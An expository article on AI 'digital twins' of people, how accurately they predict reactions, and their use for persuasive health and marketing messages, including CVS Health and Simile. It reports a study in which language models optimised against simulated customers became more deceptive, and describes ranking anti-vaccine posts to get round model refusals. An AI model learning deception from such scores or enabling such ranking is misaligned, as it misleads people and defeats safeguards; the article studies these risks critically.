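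average = 19.5*q* + 13.5(1 − *q*) = 13.5 + 6*q*

At *q* = 0.5, equivalent to a coin toss, the average is 16.5% and the personalisation gain is zero. At *q* = 0.7, the average is 17.7%, a gain of 1.2 points. Below 0.5, using the model is worse than sending everyone the same message.

Even when a coin toss chooses the message, the average is 6.5 points higher than with no message. A company that compared its personalised messages with no message could report this gain as a success of personalisation, although the model would have contributed nothing to it.

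Ana and Ben are also a favourable case for the model because their tastes are opposite. Suppose that eight smokers in ten are like Ana and two are like Ben. Sending everyone the social framing then gives 18.6%, while a model that is right 70% of the time gives 18.0%. The model would have to be right more than 80% of the time to be worth using. The more alike people are, the more accurate a model must be to improve on the best single message.

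With a minus sign in the objective, the same model gives an average call rate of 19.5 − 6*q* percent. At *q* = 0.7 this is 15.3%, 1.2 points below the result of sending both the same framing. The harm is as large as the benefit was, and for a million smokers like Ana and Ben it would mean 12,000 fewer calls. It would be hard to notice because 15.3% is still well above the 10% who call without a message, so the company could truthfully say that its warnings work.

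### When one model writes and another scores

Ana and Ben had two framings to choose from, but a language model can write hundreds. In a write-and-score loop, a language model drafts a batch of messages and a twin predicts the person's response to each. The software keeps the highest-scoring drafts and either prompts the language model for variations on them or trains it to write more like them. Then the twin scores the new batch. No real person has to read the messages until the end, so the loop can run for many rounds at little cost.

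Joon Sung Park, who led the study of interview agents and now runs Simile, said in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Simulating Humans at Scale* that Simile's clients are used to testing five to ten ideas at most. He said they are attracted by the prospect of using the scoring step to test 1,000 ideas on 1,000 subpopulations.

Testing more ideas also gives chance more opportunities. Each predicted effect is the true effect plus an error, and the draft with the highest score tends to have a large helping of both. Suppose the true effects of 100 drafts vary with a standard deviation of one percentage point, and the twin's errors do too. If both follow a normal distribution and are unrelated, the winner's predicted effect will be about 3.5 points above the average draft's, while its true effect will be only about 1.8 points above. In general,

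expected true lead = predicted lead × σ<sub>T</sub>² / (σ<sub>T</sub>² + σ<sub>E</sub>²)

where σ<sub>T</sub> and σ<sub>E</sub> are the standard deviations of the true effects and the errors. If the errors have a standard deviation of three points, the winner's predicted lead grows to about 7.9 points and its true lead shrinks to 0.8. A worse model therefore gives a more impressive forecast for a weaker message.

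Medina and Pagel showed a similar problem with real data. Besides using the causal forest, they picked the groups of customers whose savings had risen most during the experiment. The messages also appeared to have sharply reduced borrowing among these customers, but not among the forest's top customers. Medina and Pagel concluded that many of the customers picked for their increased savings had been putting their finances in order regardless of the messages.

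The errors discussed so far are random. A writing model that learns from the twin's scores can also find systematic errors, which do more damage. A twin trained only on a smoker's ratings of honest messages has no data on how she reacts to false promises, and it might give the top rating to a claim that her cravings will be gone in a day. The writing model can then learn to produce more such claims because they score well, without any intention to deceive. This can happen to a clinic as easily as to a seller, since the clinic's twin may also rate highly messages that sound helpful but do nothing.

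In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had language models write sales pitches and simulated customers choose between two competing pitches. GPT-4o-mini played all the customers, using 20 short biographies, and wrote down each customer's thoughts before giving their choice. El and Zou then trained the writing models on these choices. Sales to the simulated customers rose by 6.3%, and deceptive marketing rose by 14.0%, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful.

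Since no real customers took part, it is unclear whether deception would have sold more to people or only raised GPT-4o-mini's scores. Either way, a company that trusted the scores would have got more deceptive advertisements. A final test of the winning messages on real people would expose the ones that work only on the twin, but it would not catch an advertisement that deceives people and sells well.

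### What carries over to an advertisement

Suppose a seller obtains a clinic's model and its data on Ana, a smoker. The seller can use her profile immediately, because her income, habits and friends' smoking don't depend on who is using the data. Her sensitivity to framing may also carry over to advertising. If news of other people quitting influences her, the seller might guess that "our best-selling brand" would too. The clinic's data cannot confirm this guess, because none of its messages tried to sell her anything.

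The panel, often the most expensive part, is also reusable. Finding suitable people, obtaining their consent and interviewing them takes weeks, but a seller with access to their twins can skip these steps. Commercial panels are designed for reuse. Park told Sequoia Capital that Simile looks for the best questions to ask someone in about 15 minutes, so that the resulting agent can answer questions "way beyond the original domain". The company is also training an AI interviewer to learn as much as possible about a person as quickly as possible.

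A model built for health does not capture willingness to buy. A quitting app may have data on how badly Ana wants to stop smoking, but not on what she would pay for a packet of patches or whether a discount would change her mind. Park stressed that what people say can differ from what they do, and that language models learn largely from what people have said online. Simile therefore also trains on randomised trials, including pricing studies. Clients have raised the possibility of adding their own records, and Park gave the example of CVS Health, an American company with 90 million customers.

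An outsider who copied a clinic's model would have to collect purchase data or run new experiments to predict sales with any confidence. A company that provides health care and also sells products may already have both the model and the purchase data.

### CVS Health and Simile

CVS Health, one such company, began as a chain of pharmacies and is now also involved in insurance coverage and primary care, as Axios' *CVS wants to become the AI front door to health care* (2026) describes. Its plans for a health app depend on customers trusting it with more of their personal information.

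CVS has used Simile's technology to build what it calls "agentic twins" of real people. Srikant Narasimhan, the vice-president for customer experience and insights, said on Becker's Health IT podcast that the company had more than 100,000 of them, each built with the person's consent from a short interview, behavioural signals and spending data. IT Brew's *How CVS Health is exploring digital twin technology* reports that participants also shared demographic details such as their political affiliation, and Fierce Healthcare's *A look at how CVS is leaning on 'agentic twins'* adds diet and lifestyle. The twins also take in news from Democratic or Republican outlets, matching the person's party.

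Narasimhan set out the programme in CVS Health's *The Flight Simulator for Management*. According to the paper, the programme is based on 2.9 million responses from more than 400,000 people in over 200 "behavioral scenarios". These totals are very close to those of SocSci210, the collection of academic experiments that Kolluri and colleagues used. This may be a coincidence, since Narasimhan told IT Brew that the responses came from interviews conducted by AI. If it is not, much of the data came from participants in social science research rather than CVS customers.

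The paper's first example is a health use. Many patients do not take their medicines as prescribed, and CVS already knew that this was related to their experience of the pharmacy. CVS's researchers first checked that the twins reproduced known patterns. They then gave the twins of people on long-term medication lists of possible reasons and had them pick the most and least important, a survey method called MaxDiff. Trust in the pharmacy and confidence that it handles medicines correctly ranked highest, followed by convenience.

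The researchers also questioned the twins of patients who were not taking their medicines. They found confusion about instructions, bad experiences of service and anxiety about refills. Narasimhan said on the podcast that the anxiety about refills surprised his team. Some patients worried about starting a medicine and then being unable to get more, and the company's operational data supported the finding. Questioning twins also spared real patients from reliving experiences that involved fear or shame.

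CVS uses the same panel for selling. Its teams use the twins to sort through ideas for messages and offers on the day they come up. When the company was preparing to launch a national prescription service for pets, researchers used the panel to identify four insights into pet owners' emotions. They turned these into six concepts, which they tested for appeal, "shareability" and fit with the brand. The work took three days instead of two to three months, and produced a short list of concepts with "a higher likelihood of driving prescription fills".

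On the podcast, Narasimhan said the twins' responses described giving medicine to a pet as "an act of devotion" and not a chore, which suggested an emotional campaign. But further questions showed that emotion alone would not persuade owners. They also wanted evidence that CVS could obtain prescriptions from vets and explain side effects, so the messages had to include both.

An advertisement that appeals to people's love for their dog and then explains how the service works is not sinister, but the case shows how easily the objective changed. The same team ran both projects, and the company did not have to build a new model or ask anyone for access. A third project combined about 50 earlier studies in the twins to look for ways to increase the number of prescriptions, so by then the company was using old patient research to plan for growth.

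The two objectives also overlap, because every prescription a patient fills at CVS is a sale. This is usually fine, since a patient with high blood pressure benefits from taking her tablets and CVS benefits from selling them. Their interests differ when she could buy the medicine for less elsewhere or no longer needs it, but a model that maximises refills would send her the same reminder.

None of the published examples involves choosing a message for the individual customer a twin represents. CVS asks groups of twins about an idea, then launches the best version to real customers. This is closer to a very fast focus group than to the app that picks a message for Ana. But the twins represent individuals, and CVS says it calibrates them with its own records, so choosing messages for individuals would not require a very different system. Ricardo Mayerhofer, co-founder of another digital twin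 company, raised a related concern with IT Brew, asking what a company could infer from a twin about the real person's preferences, plans or weaknesses.

CVS has published quite a lot about its governance, mostly about accuracy. Each result has a confidence score from 0 to 100%, and the company sets the minimum score for each decision. Staff repeatedly compare the twins' answers with known results from people, and CVS recommends regular audits for accuracy and bias. Trained researchers run the studies because, as Narasimhan admits, leading questions can get almost any answer from a twin. The company also still surveys real customers and leaves the most important decisions to live studies.

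Beyond accuracy, the company monitors "tone, fairness and safety", according to an article for the general public by CVS Health (2026). The article includes new marketing campaigns and taking medicines as prescribed among the things the twins can help with. Neither publication names a use of the twins that CVS rules out, though its contracts or internal policies may contain such limits. Under the published rules, a team could use the twins to find out which worry would most reliably make anxious patients refill their prescriptions. The study could pass every check if the answer was accurate and the resulting message was polite, safe and fair to different groups.

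CVS is also an investor in Simile. The start-up announced $100 million in funding in early 2026 in *The Simulation Company*. On 30 July it announced another $200 million at a valuation of $2 billion, in a round led by the investment firm Greenoaks (Dina, 2026, *Simile raises $200M to survey AI ‘twins’ of real consumers*). *Funds and Two Billion Valuation for Simile* (Thomas, 2026) lists the venture arm of CVS among the returning investors. This investment is a reason for some caution about the company's claim that its simulations agree with known findings up to 95% of the time.

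Thomas reports that Simile has just over 50 employees and that its model has run tens of millions of simulations for very large companies in health care, finance and media. Simile's stated mission is to simulate all eight billion people on earth.

Much of Simile's business has nothing to do with health. The customers it names include the investment app Wealthfront, the Australian telecoms company Telstra, the drinks maker Suntory, the Brazilian bank Itaú and a private equity firm. Index Ventures' *Simulating Society at Scale* (2026) adds the consultancy Deloitte and the polling company Gallup, which also helps Simile recruit people. Some clients use the simulations to rehearse announcements to investors or predict the outcome of lawsuits. PYMNTS's *Simile Raises $200 Million for AI Digital Twin Service* reports that U.S. Bank, which Simile does not list as a customer, also tests its messages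 and campaigns on synthetic audiences.

PYMNTS reports that Simile developed its first model from two-hour interviews with 1,000 people. Park and colleagues' study at Stanford had the same design, and its participants agreed only to academic use of their data. It is unclear whether the company used those transcripts or conducted new interviews.

*The Human Layer of AI*, published by Bain Capital Ventures, another Simile investor, says the technology could predict whether a customer will buy, whether a patient will follow a treatment and how a voter will react. Park told Sequoia Capital that Simile was not going into simulating elections "right now".

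## How accurately models predict people, on average and one by one

CVS asks its twins how groups of customers would react, whereas an app that chooses a message for Ana has to predict how Ana herself would react. A little algebra shows why a model can do one of these well and the other badly. Treat the response of person *x* to message *m* as a sum of four parts:

response(*x*, *m*) = μ + *a*<sub>m</sub> + *b*<sub>x</sub> + *c*<sub>xm</sub>

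Here μ is the average response of all people to all messages, *a* is how much more or less people respond to this message than to the average one, *b* is the person's general tendency to respond more or less than others, and *c* is her particular taste for this message. A ministry choosing one poster needs only *a*, and a company deciding whom to contact can use *b*. Sending different messages to different people is worthwhile only if *c* is large and the model can predict it. For Ana and Ben, the two framings had the same average effect, so all of the gain from personalisation came from *c*.

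### Forecasting average effects

In 2026 Ashwini Ashokkumar, Luke Hewitt and colleagues published in *Nature* a large test of how well language models predict average effects. They collected 70 survey experiments on nationally representative American samples, with 119,330 participants and 469 effects. The original researchers had preregistered all 70, committing to a plan before collecting data. Ashokkumar and colleagues gave GPT-4 descriptions of hypothetical respondents, together with the material and questions from each experiment, and had it simulate their answers. They took the difference between the average simulated answers in two conditions as the predicted effect and compared it with the real one.

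The predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. Some of the results may have been in GPT-4's training data, but the correlation stayed high for studies that were not yet public when those data ended. Prominent open-weight models, which anyone can download, also did well. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024) first described the work and gave the correlation of 0.85 that Miller reported, along with a correlation of 0.90 for unpublished studies. Both figures come from an earlier version of the archive, with fewer participants.

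A correlation across many different experiments probably overstates how well a model can choose between similar messages. Some opinions are much easier to shift than others, and part of a model's score can come from predicting which ones those are. The second archive in the *Nature* study is closer to a campaign's problem because it contains 606 effects from 15 megastudies, which are large experiments that test many interventions at once, usually against the same outcome. The correlations were lower there but still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts, which suggests that experts also find it hard to pick the best of several reasonable messages.

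GPT-4 also overestimated the effects, predicting about twice the real ones according to Steve Bickley, a researcher at the Queensland University of Technology who wrote an account of the study. This matters little for ranking messages but a lot for budgets. Suppose a health agency plans to post 100,000 leaflets at $1 each, and the model predicts that they will raise calls to a quitline by four percentage points. That is 4,000 extra calls at $25 each. If the true effect is two points, each extra call costs $50, and the agency might have done better to spend the money elsewhere.

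Combining GPT-4's predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone. The researchers also surveyed 460 social scientists about how they would probably use such predictions and what risks they saw. They then tested several uses on their archives, including piloting a study, choosing which interventions to try and finding effects that need replication. They also examined the risks of misuse and bias. Bickley reports that accuracy was broadly good across demographic groups but somewhat better for white and Republican samples.

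### Ranking posts that discourage vaccination

To study misuse, the researchers tested whether GPT-4 could identify the social media posts most likely to reduce people's intention to get a COVID-19 vaccine. A model may refuse to write an anti-vaccine post but still predict how a hypothetical reader would answer a survey question after reading one. Someone who already has a few hundred such posts could run this prediction on each and spread the most damaging ones. Bickley concludes that safeguards may need to cover ranking and targeting as well as writing.

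It would be hard to design a safeguard that stops people from using models to choose which misleading posts to spread, because a health department might run the same predictions to decide which posts to rebut first. This misuse also needs only what current models do best, which is ranking posts by their average effect. Someone who pushes a post to a million people does not have to predict which readers it will sway. The ranking is still useful if the predicted effects are too large, as long as the order is roughly right.

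### From average effects to differences between people

*The AI interviewer* cites a study in which Cui and colleagues used GPT-4 to replicate 154 psychology experiments. GPT-4 reproduced 76% of main effects, which are the average effects of a single factor, but only 47% of interactions, in which the effect of one factor depends on another. The other factor may be a second feature of the experiment or a trait of the participant. Since *c* is an interaction between a person and a message, the lower rate for interactions is a bad sign for personalisation.

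*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), a Columbia University study published in *Science Advances* in 2026, directly tested predictions about individuals. It used Twin-2K-500, a public dataset of about 2,000 Americans who each spent nearly two and a half hours answering more than 500 questions. These covered demographics, personality, cognitive ability, economic preferences, classic experiments on biased judgement, and prices. To make each person's digital twin, the researchers put all of that person's answers into the prompt of the language model GPT-4.1.

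*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement* (2026) reports that in an earlier test, these twins' accuracy averaged 71.7%, or 87.7% of the rate at which people matched their own earlier answers, though the twins reproduced only about half of the behavioural effects. Peng and colleagues added a comparison missing from that test, with twins made from demographic facts alone. They also invited the same people back for 19 new studies, in which 1,784 of them took part. The studies had 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share an article or likelihood of applying for a job.

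Like Kolluri and colleagues, the researchers scored accuracy as one minus the average error, with error expressed as a fraction of the scale. They also calculated the correlation between the twins' answers and those of the real people for each outcome.

| What the prompt contained | Accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
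| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| All of the person's earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Twins built from the full profile were 0.002 more accurate than twins built from 14 demographic facts, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.37), but the correlation between predictions and real answers did improve. To see how this can happen, suppose Ana would rate a warning 2 out of 7 and Ben would rate it 4. If they have similar demographics, the demographic twins might predict 3 for both, while the full-profile twins might predict 3 for Ana and 5 for Ben. Every prediction is one point off, so the accuracy is the same, but only the full-profile twins correctly rank Ben above Ana.

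The researchers compare a correlation of 0.197 to the one between height and intelligence. If predictions and answers follow normal distributions, a sender can use predictions with that correlation to pick which of two people will give the higher answer 56% of the time, compared with 55% using the demographic facts and 50% by coin toss. Not all of the 0.197 reflects particular tastes. A correlation across people on one question mixes *b* with *c*, so a twin can score higher by predicting that someone is generally agreeable. Even the prompt with no personal information scored 0.080, because participants in some studies saw different versions of the material.

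Park and colleagues reported a much higher correlation for their interview agents, but they calculated it across the questions each person answered. Most people agree with some statements more than others, so a model can do well on that measure by predicting what people in general think.

Changing the language model made little difference. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, DeepSeek, several versions of Gemini including Gemini 3 Pro, and a GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the dataset, and the highest correlation from any version was 0.232. The strongest models of late 2026 may do better, though Park and colleagues gained little when they switched their agents to one of them.

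Some of the lowest correlations were on the types of questions that matter for choosing messages. The twins did worse than usual when one answer was more socially desirable, when people had to judge something as good or bad, and when different participants saw different material. A study of smokers' reactions to several warnings would have all three features.

The twins' average answers were not very accurate either. They missed the human average by 0.35 standard deviations, roughly the error expected from asking only ten real people. This is compatible with the *Nature* results, because those concern the difference between two conditions. If a model overstates smokers' wish to quit by the same amount with and without a warning, the error cancels when one average is subtracted from the other.

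### How the twins' errors would mislead a clinic or a seller

Peng and colleagues describe five distortions in the twins' answers, the most basic of which is that the answers are too alike. They varied less than people's answers on 154 of the 164 outcomes. The twins' answers were also closer to those of a model with no personal information (an average gap of 17.5% of the scale) than to those of the people they represented (25.2%). A clinic testing a frightening warning on twins could therefore miss the few smokers who would react badly, because their twins would answer much like everyone else's. An advertiser could miss the few enthusiasts who would pay full price, and conclude that one advertisement suits everybody.

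Where the twins differed from one another, the differences followed stereotypes. Full twins differed from those made from demographic facts by only 13.2% of the scale. Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'* gives the example of a twin that answers as an average woman instead of the individual woman it represents. A clinic using such twins might send every young man the message that suits young men in general, even if his own answers suggested a different one. An advertiser would pay for 500 answers and get targeting little better than 14 answers could provide.

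Simulated people can also be too consistent. *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks* (2026) used profiles from real surveys to simulate whether people believe and share misinformation. The simulated answers correlated modestly with the real ones but exaggerated the link between believing a claim and sharing it. A health campaign that relied on them would pay too little attention to people who share false claims without believing them. An advertiser might similarly overestimate how many people who like a product will buy it.

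The twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, and moderate political views and religious habits. In the United States, smoking is more common among people with less education and lower incomes, so a quit-smoking campaign would get its least accurate predictions for many of the people it most needs to reach. A company advertising cheap cigarettes would have the same problem, but it would matter little to one advertising luxury watches, whose customers tend to have higher incomes.

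Peng and colleagues also found ideological biases in favour of both people and technology. The twins' answers showed more trust in others than the real participants' did, more willingness to pay taxes for everyone's health care, and more acceptance of hiring by algorithm. The twins also rated online targeting as less intrusive. A health agency could therefore overestimate public support for its programme, and both the agency and an advertiser could underestimate how much people resent messages that seem to draw on too much personal information.

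The last distortion is *hyper-rationality*. The twins tended to get factual questions right when people did not, and their answers showed stronger quantitative intuition. A clinic might test a leaflet full of risk percentages on its twins, get good results, and then find that patients cannot follow it. The twins also did not show the *attraction effect*, in which adding a clearly worse option makes a similar but better one more popular. A seller who tested such a decoy on twins would wrongly conclude that it does not work.

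This makes the twins poor at finding new ways to exploit people's errors of judgement, but it offers little protection against familiar ones, which sellers can read about themselves. The twins showed a strong *default effect*, the tendency to stay with a preselected option, in a classic experiment but none in a new one. Peng and colleagues think the model had probably picked up the classic result from its training data.

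### Predictions from purchase histories

Survey answers may be the wrong data for predicting purchases. In *Large Behavior Model*, Modecrua, Pachtrachai and Kraisingkorn (2026), who work for the AI company Amity, used shopping records instead. They trained a small open model on about 160,000 transactions by 1,500 customers of a retailer. Each prompt includes a profile of the customer's past shopping, such as her favourite categories, sensitivity to price and use of promotions. The software also looks up three similar products for each decision, and the model predicts what the customer would do.

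The researchers tested the model on other baskets from the same customers. It had to recognise products a customer had bought, reject products she had not, complete a partly filled basket and predict her response to a promotion. The best version averaged 88.7%, compared with 80.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

Those scores are far better than the Columbia twins', but they come from a different task. People often buy the same groceries repeatedly, and another test in the paper suggests that the model relies heavily on this. Accuracy was near chance when the prompt gave no evidence of how a product related to the customer's past purchases. Listing the names of similar items raised it to about 60%, and a single line stating the similarity raised it to 95.9%. A fairer test of individual prediction would also compare the model with a rule that people buy what they bought before, but the headline comparison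 is only with GPT-5.5.

GPT-5.5 did better than the retail model at telling a customer's real shopping trip from a decoy, a task that may depend more on the individual. It was right 81.2% of the time, compared with 68.9% for the retail model. Modecrua and colleagues suggest that this is because they fine-tuned the retail model for segments of customers, such as people at the same stage of life, and not for each person. They found that training on one person's purchases can work better, but only if the purchase history is long enough.

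In a test with 662 customers, the fine-tuning improved the prediction of purchases by 15.2 percentage points, but it improved the prediction of responses to promotions, the task closest to persuasion, by only 2.7. Even a perfect score would not measure uplift, the increase in purchases that a promotion causes, because the records do not show whether a customer who used a discount would have bought the product anyway.

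The same problem affects the paper's voucher results. The model ranked a redeemed voucher above an unredeemed one 77% of the time without any training on data from the online marketplace Lazada, and 83% of the time after training on it.

The advantage also shrank or vanished with other kinds of data. On data from Shopee, another marketplace, the retail model scored 0.65 on this kind of ranking measure, while GPT-5.5 scored 0.825. On Twin-2K-500, a version trained on a grocery survey scored 71.7% for 414 people it had not seen, about one point more than GPT-5.5. Purchase histories seem very good for predicting more purchases of the same kind, but there is little sign yet that they reveal how a person thinks.

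### Predictions from interviews

Companies such as Simile build digital twins from interviews, hoping that a conversation will reveal what a questionnaire misses. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration*, using real marketing material from a North American maker of windows and doors. They randomly assigned homeowners to either an AI interviewer that asked follow-up questions or a fixed list of questions answered aloud. Each person's twin then predicted their reactions to two mailers, two commercials and two sets of three claims, none of which had come up in the interview.

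| | Accuracy of predicted ratings | Pairs of claims in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed questions: demographic facts only | 0.726 | 63% |
| Fixed questions: full twin | 0.742 | 67% |
| AI interviewer: demographic facts only | 0.731 | 66% |
| AI interviewer: full twin | 0.743 | 67% |

The last column shows the share of pairs that the twin put in the same order as the person, calculated as (1 + τ)/2, where τ is Kendall's τ, the paper's measure of agreement between rankings. The full twins also had each person's answers to short questionnaires about their consumer attitudes. The full twins' advantage over demographic facts was statistically significant on both measures for the group with fixed questions, but on neither for the group with the AI interviewer.

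Of the tasks discussed so far, the ranking task is the most similar to choosing a message for one person. A person's general generosity cannot affect the order in which she ranks three claims, so *b* drops out and only *a* and *c* remain. Demographic facts alone produced most of the improvement over a coin toss, and some of that improvement probably comes from claims that nearly everyone prefers. Personal data added between two and four percentage points.

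In one of the two sets, participants ranked the claims by how much each one worried them. A company that can predict a customer's ranking can use it to reassure her about her main concern or to exploit it.

The AI interviewer drew out 8.1 minutes of talk, compared with 4.3 for the fixed questions, and covered more themes, but the twins built from its interviews were no more accurate. It was more useful for learning what customers in general want. For about $5,000 per method, AI interviews uncovered 238 distinct customer needs, compared with 188 from fixed questions and 109 from professional interviewers. A health service could use the same method to find out what stops people from quitting, and write better messages for everyone without predicting how any one person would respond.

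Deng and colleagues compared people's explanations with their twins' to find out why the predictions were wrong. Predictions were worse when the interview had not covered the person's reasons, and when the twin gave different reasons from the person. People often reacted quickly and intuitively, especially to pictures and videos, while the twins' explanations were more deliberate. Giving a twin the person's response to one similar item, such as the other mailer, made its predicted ratings more accurate. As with Han and colleagues' smokers, the extra rating may have helped only by showing how generously the person rates.

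These results are less favourable to interviews than Park and colleagues' were. Deng and colleagues point out that Park's interviews covered many of the same subjects as the survey questions, including politics and family background, so the transcripts may already have contained some of the answers. Park and colleagues later removed 27 overlapping questions, which answers part of this objection, but discussion of a related subject can still reveal an answer.

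Another test, HugAgent, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and other institutions, measures how well models infer what people already think and how well they predict people's responses to something new. *麻省理工等提出HugAgent* (2026), from the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, reports that the test used interviews with 54 people. The best model inferred their current beliefs with 77.6% accuracy but predicted their answers about new situations with 68.6% accuracy. The participants were 85.7% consistent with their own answers after two weeks.

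The interviews raised GPT-4o's accuracy on new situations from 39.8% to 63.1%, a much larger gain than Deng and colleagues found. But longer interviews did not reliably improve accuracy further, and one model's accuracy fell from 61.8% to 59.0% as it received more of the conversation.

A sender who wants to spend money only on persuadable people needs to predict whether each person will change their mind. On HugAgent's questions about health care, GPT-4o got this right only 49.4% of the time. When it did predict a change, it got the direction right 88.9% of the time.

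### How far weak prediction limits the harm

Weak individual prediction limits a tobacco company and a clinic equally, because both need the model to predict which message will work better on a particular person. Suppose a model predicted this difference as well as the Columbia twins predicted people's answers, and so picked the better framing 56% of the time. In the example of Ana and Ben, where average calls were 13.5 + 6*q* percent, the clinic would gain about 0.36 percentage points out of a possible three. A company that reversed the objective would lower the call rate by the same amount. A health team therefore cannot argue that its twins are accurate enough to personalise warnings but too inaccurate to be worth stealing.

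Even a gain of 0.36 percentage points would mean about 3,600 more calls among a million smokers like Ana and Ben, if the prediction were also accurate for real people receiving the messages. Sending a different text costs almost nothing, so a small gain can be worthwhile for either side.

The limit also applies only to uses that depend on *c*. Ranking anti-vaccine posts requires average effects, which models predict fairly well. Finding people to exploit may not require a prediction, since a smoker's record already shows how dependent she is. Likewise, a health agency can use a model to choose one good warning for everyone, and a clinic can offer extra help to its most dependent patients.

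Future improvements may be less even. If better individual prediction comes from records of what people do, sellers will probably have it first. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) notes that published research has lacked twins built from the mixed records that companies already collect through loyalty schemes, customer databases and repeated surveys. The retail model partly fills that gap, and its best results were on purchases. Retailers can see within days whether a customer bought something, while a clinic may wait six months to learn whether a smoker has quit, and often never finds out.

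## What personalised messages do to real people

A better prediction matters to a clinic or an advertiser only if the message it selects changes what people do. Researchers can test this by sending messages to real people. To measure the gain from personalisation, they must also send the best single message to a comparison group, which many experiments lack.

### A bank tries customer twins

In September 2026, researchers at the consultancy Oliver Wyman and Columbia Business School released a working paper about a bank that used digital twins of its customers. *A bank tested AI customer twins for marketing* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes the paper's two field experiments, which involved about 330,000 customers. In one, the bank offered credit cards, and in the other it encouraged customers to have their salaries paid into the bank. The bank used its existing models to help select the customers,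 and twins built from account and spending data to help choose how to present the offer. A comparison group received the bank's usual messages.

Conversions were 6% higher with the twins for credit cards and 25% higher for payroll transfers. These are relative increases, so if 200 in every 10,000 customers normally accepted each offer, 12 more would accept the credit card and 50 more the payroll transfer. The credit card result was only marginally significant, so it could easily be due to chance.

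The customers in the twin group also received more varied messages, which may have helped without any prediction. If a bank sends everyone the same wording, any weakness in it affects every customer, and people who have seen it several times may stop reading. The bank could have tested this by sending a third group the same varied messages at random. Any advantage of the twin group over that group would come from matching messages to people. A fourth group, in which everyone received the best of the new messages, would have shown how much personalisation adds over a single good message.

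The first 12 authors work for Oliver Wyman, which funded the research. As a consultancy, it has a commercial reason to want a result it can show clients. The figures may still be right, but researchers choose which outcomes to count and which tests to publish, so an independent repeat would be valuable.

Two earlier results also suggest caution. Banorte's seven savings messages did not differ significantly in their effects, and the Columbia twins that Peng and colleagues tested predicted survey answers little better than demographic facts did. But as Nordqvist points out, choosing between a bank's messages is a different task and uses different data. Spending records may predict whether someone wants a credit card better than 500 survey answers do.

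### Personality-matched advertisements on Facebook

Much of the fame of personalised persuasion comes from Facebook experiments that Matz and colleagues published in 2017. Advertisements styled to match the user's personality, such as extraverted advertisements for extraverts, drew up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases than mismatched or unpersonalised ones.

These are the largest differences, and comparing personalised advertisements with mismatched ones exaggerates the gain from personalisation. For Ana and Ben, the two smokers in the earlier example, it would have doubled the apparent gain.

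In 2018 Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson objected that Facebook had not assigned the advertisements at random. An advertiser chooses an audience, but Facebook's software selects who in that audience sees the advertisement, and it favours people who are predicted to respond. If it showed the extraverted make-up advertisement to extraverts who often buy make-up, and the introverted one to extraverts who seldom do, the matched advertisement would sell more even if its style made no difference.

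Matz and colleagues replied that Facebook's optimisation was highly unlikely to explain their results. Each advertisement did better with the group it was designed for, which gives them some support. If the software had simply found better customers for one advertisement, that advertisement should have done better among both extraverts and introverts. But the software can learn separately within each audience, so this pattern does not rule out optimisation. Only an experiment that randomly assigns each person an advertisement could do that.

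Researchers later tested political advertisements matched to personality by asking people to rate how persuasive the advertisements were. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* reports a consistent but small benefit across four studies. From a simulation of 100,000 people, the researchers estimated that replacing a typical mismatch with a perfect match would persuade 2,490 more of them. They counted anyone whose rating passed the midpoint of a five-point scale as persuaded, but someone who rates an advertisement 3.1 instead of 2.9 has not necessarily changed their vote. Telling people that they are being targeted does not seem to help much. In three further studies, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, added pop-up warnings to targeted advertisements, which still kept their persuasive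 advantage.

### Political messages and conversations

Tappin and colleagues (2023) tested targeting much as a well-funded campaign might. They tried messages on real people, used machine learning to estimate which message worked best on which kind of person, and then showed new participants the message predicted to work best on them. When all the messages concerned the same policy, targeting beat the alternative strategies by an average of 70% or more.

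The advantage of targeting depended on the issue. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) point out in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* that even randomly chosen messages in that experiment changed opinions on a universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. Only targeted messages clearly changed opinions on an immigration policy. Tappin and colleagues also found no further benefit from targeting by more than one personal trait.

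In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had GPT-4 tailor messages of about 200 words to individual participants in real time, using between one and nine facts about each person's demographics and politics. Other participants received a message written for the wrong traits or one that GPT-4 wrote without any personal data. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of message shifted support compared with a control group.

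| Issue | Written for the person's traits | Written without personal data | Written for the wrong traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.02 | 6.37 | 8.03 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.29 | 11.94 | 4.21 |
| Support for NATO | 5.62 | 8.37 | 0.96 |
| Renewable energy | 0.41 | 1.07 | 0.14 |
| Weighted average | 4.83 | 6.20 | 3.12 |

A message with no personal data therefore had an effect of about six points, and personalisation reduced this by 1.4 points. The difference was not significant (p = 0.226), but the p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −3.6 to +0.8 points for the change, so a large gain is unlikely. Each additional fact about the person added 0.13 points on average, which could be chance. On digital privacy, messages tailored to the wrong traits worked as well as correctly tailored ones.

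A chatbot might make better use of personal data than a fixed text, because it can adapt to each reply. Salvi and colleagues (2025) had people debate either GPT-4 or another person. People who debated GPT-4 when it had demographic facts about them had 81.2% higher odds of ending up closer to their opponent's position than people who debated a human who lacked such facts. For example, if 30 in 100 people moved towards the human's position, about 44 in 100 would move towards GPT-4's.

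This comparison changes both the debater and the information the debater has, so it does not measure how much personalisation helps. Without the facts, GPT-4 was not significantly better than the human debaters. That suggests the facts helped, but a fair test would compare GPT-4 with and without them.

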